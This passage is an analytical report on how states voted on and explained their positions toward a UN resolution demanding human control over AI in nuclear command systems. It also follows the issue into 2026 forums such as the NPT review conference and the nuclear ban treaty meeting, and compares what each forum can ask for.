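The agenda vote is the most revealing because five nuclear-armed states opposed a paragraph that only committed the Assembly to discuss the subject again and did not require any state to disclose anything. The American vote may have been partly procedural, since the United States had asked sponsors to bring back their nuclear resolutions every two or three years instead of annually.

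The votes are weaker evidence of states' views on openness itself. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all asked for votes on the text as a whole or on parts of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), but the committee never voted separately on the demand for human control or the request for published policies. A state that could accept only one of these therefore had no way to show that in its vote.

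America's allies were also reluctant. No member of NATO voted for the text in the committee. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on it but voted to keep the subject on the agenda. Australia voted in favor, and its delegate said the international community expects transparency about nuclear policies.

### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Russia told the committee that it made no sense to separate AI in nuclear command from the wider military balance, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such sensitive discussions. It also argued that any commitment would be open to conflicting interpretations because states had no shared definition of AI or human control. This is a fair criticism of the text, but the resolution's third paragraph calls for the "common understandings" that Russia considers missing, and Russia also voted against discussing the subject in 2026.

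India's delegate gave a more sympathetic explanation for abstaining. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records him as saying that AI in NC3 raises questions, but that it could also improve these systems and that states should not stigmatize a whole technology. He added that humans would make any decision to use India's nuclear weapons. A SIPRI study published weeks earlier had listed India among the states with no clear position. India seems to have made this public statement because it needed to explain its abstention. Its foreign secretary made a similar statement in Geneva three months later.

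In its explanation, as summarized by RSIS, Pakistan said the text left out dangers beyond NC3 and ignored differences in how states manage their command systems and disclose information about them. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, Pakistan came closest to objecting openly to disclosure. Its position has some logic, since a small nuclear force may depend more on secrecy than a large one. Pakistan was also the only one of the nine to vote for the paragraph on AI's weaknesses.

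RSIS describes China's reasoning on the resolution as similar to that of the other recognized nuclear powers. China explained its view of transparency more clearly when it discussed its vote on a Japanese disarmament resolution, saying that transparency measures should be voluntary and suit each country's circumstances, and that states should not try to impose uniform standards. The AI resolution also made disclosure voluntary, which may be one reason China abstained instead of voting against it.

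### Why three governments opposed a text close to their own promise

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in informing and executing nuclear decisions, and the resolution's preamble quotes that wording. They explained their opposition to the resolution in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement on nine nuclear drafts with only three sentences on this one. They said the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI and repeated their promise.

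This complaint has some merit. The preamble welcomes AI that could support disarmament or reduce nuclear risks, but not AI that could make a command system work better. A government that hopes to use AI to catch false alarms could reasonably want the text to mention that use. But the complaint does not explain why the governments that made it voted against the resolution rather than abstaining. Japan also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and it abstained. Australia voted for the resolution even though it thought the text should say more about opportunities.

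Another reason, ORF suggests, is that the major nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid future commitments that could limit their strategy. RSIS similarly thinks they were guarding against the expectations that even a nonbinding resolution can create. A government can more easily change a promise whose wording it controls, as the Trump administration did when it shortened the American promise seven months after the committee vote.

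The United States also objects to the UN making rules for military AI in general. In the same session it voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, quote the US warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralised control" over the technology. Britain and France neither voted against the broader resolution nor abstained, so they seem to object to the nuclear text in particular rather than to UN discussion of military AI.

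All three governments submitted national reports to the NPT review conference that included language on human control, and so did Russia. These states seem willing to publish a general promise in their own words, but they oppose a text in which others demand human control and ask how they put it into practice.

### Whether a demand for human control legitimizes nuclear weapons

Some non-nuclear states had a different worry, that a demand for human control could seem to accept nuclear use as long as a human gives the order. The American declaration on military AI had already prompted the same concern. Zimbabwe (2025) addressed it when explaining its vote, saying that it supported the text "not as a license for any use or threat of use" but as a demand for human control until states eliminate nuclear weapons.

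The sponsors had anticipated the problem. Each of the first three operative paragraphs includes the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and the preamble states that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. This wording evidently satisfied many governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons. It was probably not the main obstacle for the United States, Britain and France, since they said in their joint statement that they share the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

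Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that the sponsors had weakened it so much in search of agreement, when the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. The concessions did help with Switzerland, which voted for the resolution and praised the sponsors for making the text more focused and balanced. But Switzerland also thought the resolution did not explain what human control requires for nuclear weapons or how the follow-up work should proceed. It abstained on the paragraph about AI's weaknesses, partly because malfunctions and intrusions affect ordinary computers too. This is a useful correction, since a faulty computer chip caused the false alarm of June 1980.

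### What happened in 2026

The issue came up next at the NPT review conference in May 2026, where a call for human control was dropped from the draft final document before the conference ended without agreement. The two bodies' rules help explain the different outcomes. The Assembly adopts resolutions by majority vote, so it could pass its text over the objections of six nuclear-armed states. The NPT conference works by consensus, which lets a single government have a sentence removed.

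The plan to let members question the five recognized nuclear-weapon states about their national reports would have been a practical way to follow up the Assembly's request, but it lapsed with the conference.

The five also hold regular talks among themselves. Discussing the subject there would fit Russia's demand that nuclear-armed states take it up first, and governments may speak more freely in private. But as of July, the Arms Control Association knew of no such talks on putting human control into practice, and outsiders would learn of any progress only if the five chose to announce it.

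The Assembly returned to disarmament in October, with AI in nuclear command on its provisional agenda. This allowed a debate but did not guarantee a second resolution. The best-documented discussion took place outside the formal meetings. On October 14, according to SIPRI (2026), the institute and Sweden's UN mission held a public event on how military AI could affect the escalation of a nuclear crisis. The speakers, who included a UN disarmament official, discussed whether the danger requires new measures or only changes to existing ones. Sweden had abstained on Mexico's resolution a year earlier, so governments that did not support it may still be willing to work on the problem.

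Campaigners for the 2021 nuclear ban treaty took up the subject next. At a campaign event on November 29, the day before the week of the treaty's first review conference, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that fast AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). He added that governments, which already have to judge each other's intentions, will now also have to keep track of how complicated software behaves.

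On December 4 the treaty's 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that they warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". Resolution 80/23 does not mention early warning, so a government with a narrow definition of command systems could exclude its satellites and radars. The parties' wording better covers the uses of AI most likely to mislead a leader.

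All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Nearly 150 governments were represented, including 26 that had signed the treaty without ratifying it and 46 observers. These governments can keep the subject in the news, but they have no access to the systems they are worried about.

### What each forum can ask for

A government that wants more information could raise the issue in several places, each with a different set of missing states.

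| Forum | What it could ask for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Published policies and regular debates | Includes every UN member, but none has to comply |
| NPT review conference | Answers about national reports | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined; North Korea says it has left |
| Talks among the five | Shared definitions, notifications and some technical detail | The other four nuclear-armed states and all non-nuclear states |
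| Nuclear ban treaty | A common standard for human control | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| REAIM summits | Good military practice and the broader 2022 promise | China did not endorse the 2024 text |
| Conference on Disarmament | A binding treaty | Most UN members; any participant can block progress |

The REAIM summits on military AI can attract governments that would avoid a nuclear disarmament meeting. About 60 of the 100 countries at the 2024 summit in Seoul accepted its text, including four nuclear-armed states (GZERO Media, 2024). But governments choose whether to endorse each text, so a summit cannot hold a country's rivals to the same promise if they stay away.

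A new UN group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament could take up the technical side. The Assembly approved the group in the same session by 170 votes to 2, and its first meeting is due in 2027. In committee, only the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States objected to the cost. Russia argued that experts cannot design verification before states know what an agreement will limit, and said it would not take part or give the group's work any weight in future negotiations.

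Russia's argument is stronger for software than for warheads. The tools for finding an automated launch switch differ from those for testing a warning model, so experts would first need to know which one a treaty covered. But they could still usefully compare the options before negotiations began. The group's subject is disarmament, so its members would probably need a new mandate to examine command software.

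The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the only forum in the table that both includes all nine nuclear-armed states and exists to negotiate treaties. It works by consensus. In their joint statement, the United States, Britain and France complained that two states had for decades blocked talks there on banning the production of material for nuclear weapons. Inspectors already know how to measure that material, so a ban on producing it is a much easier subject for a treaty than AI in a warning center.
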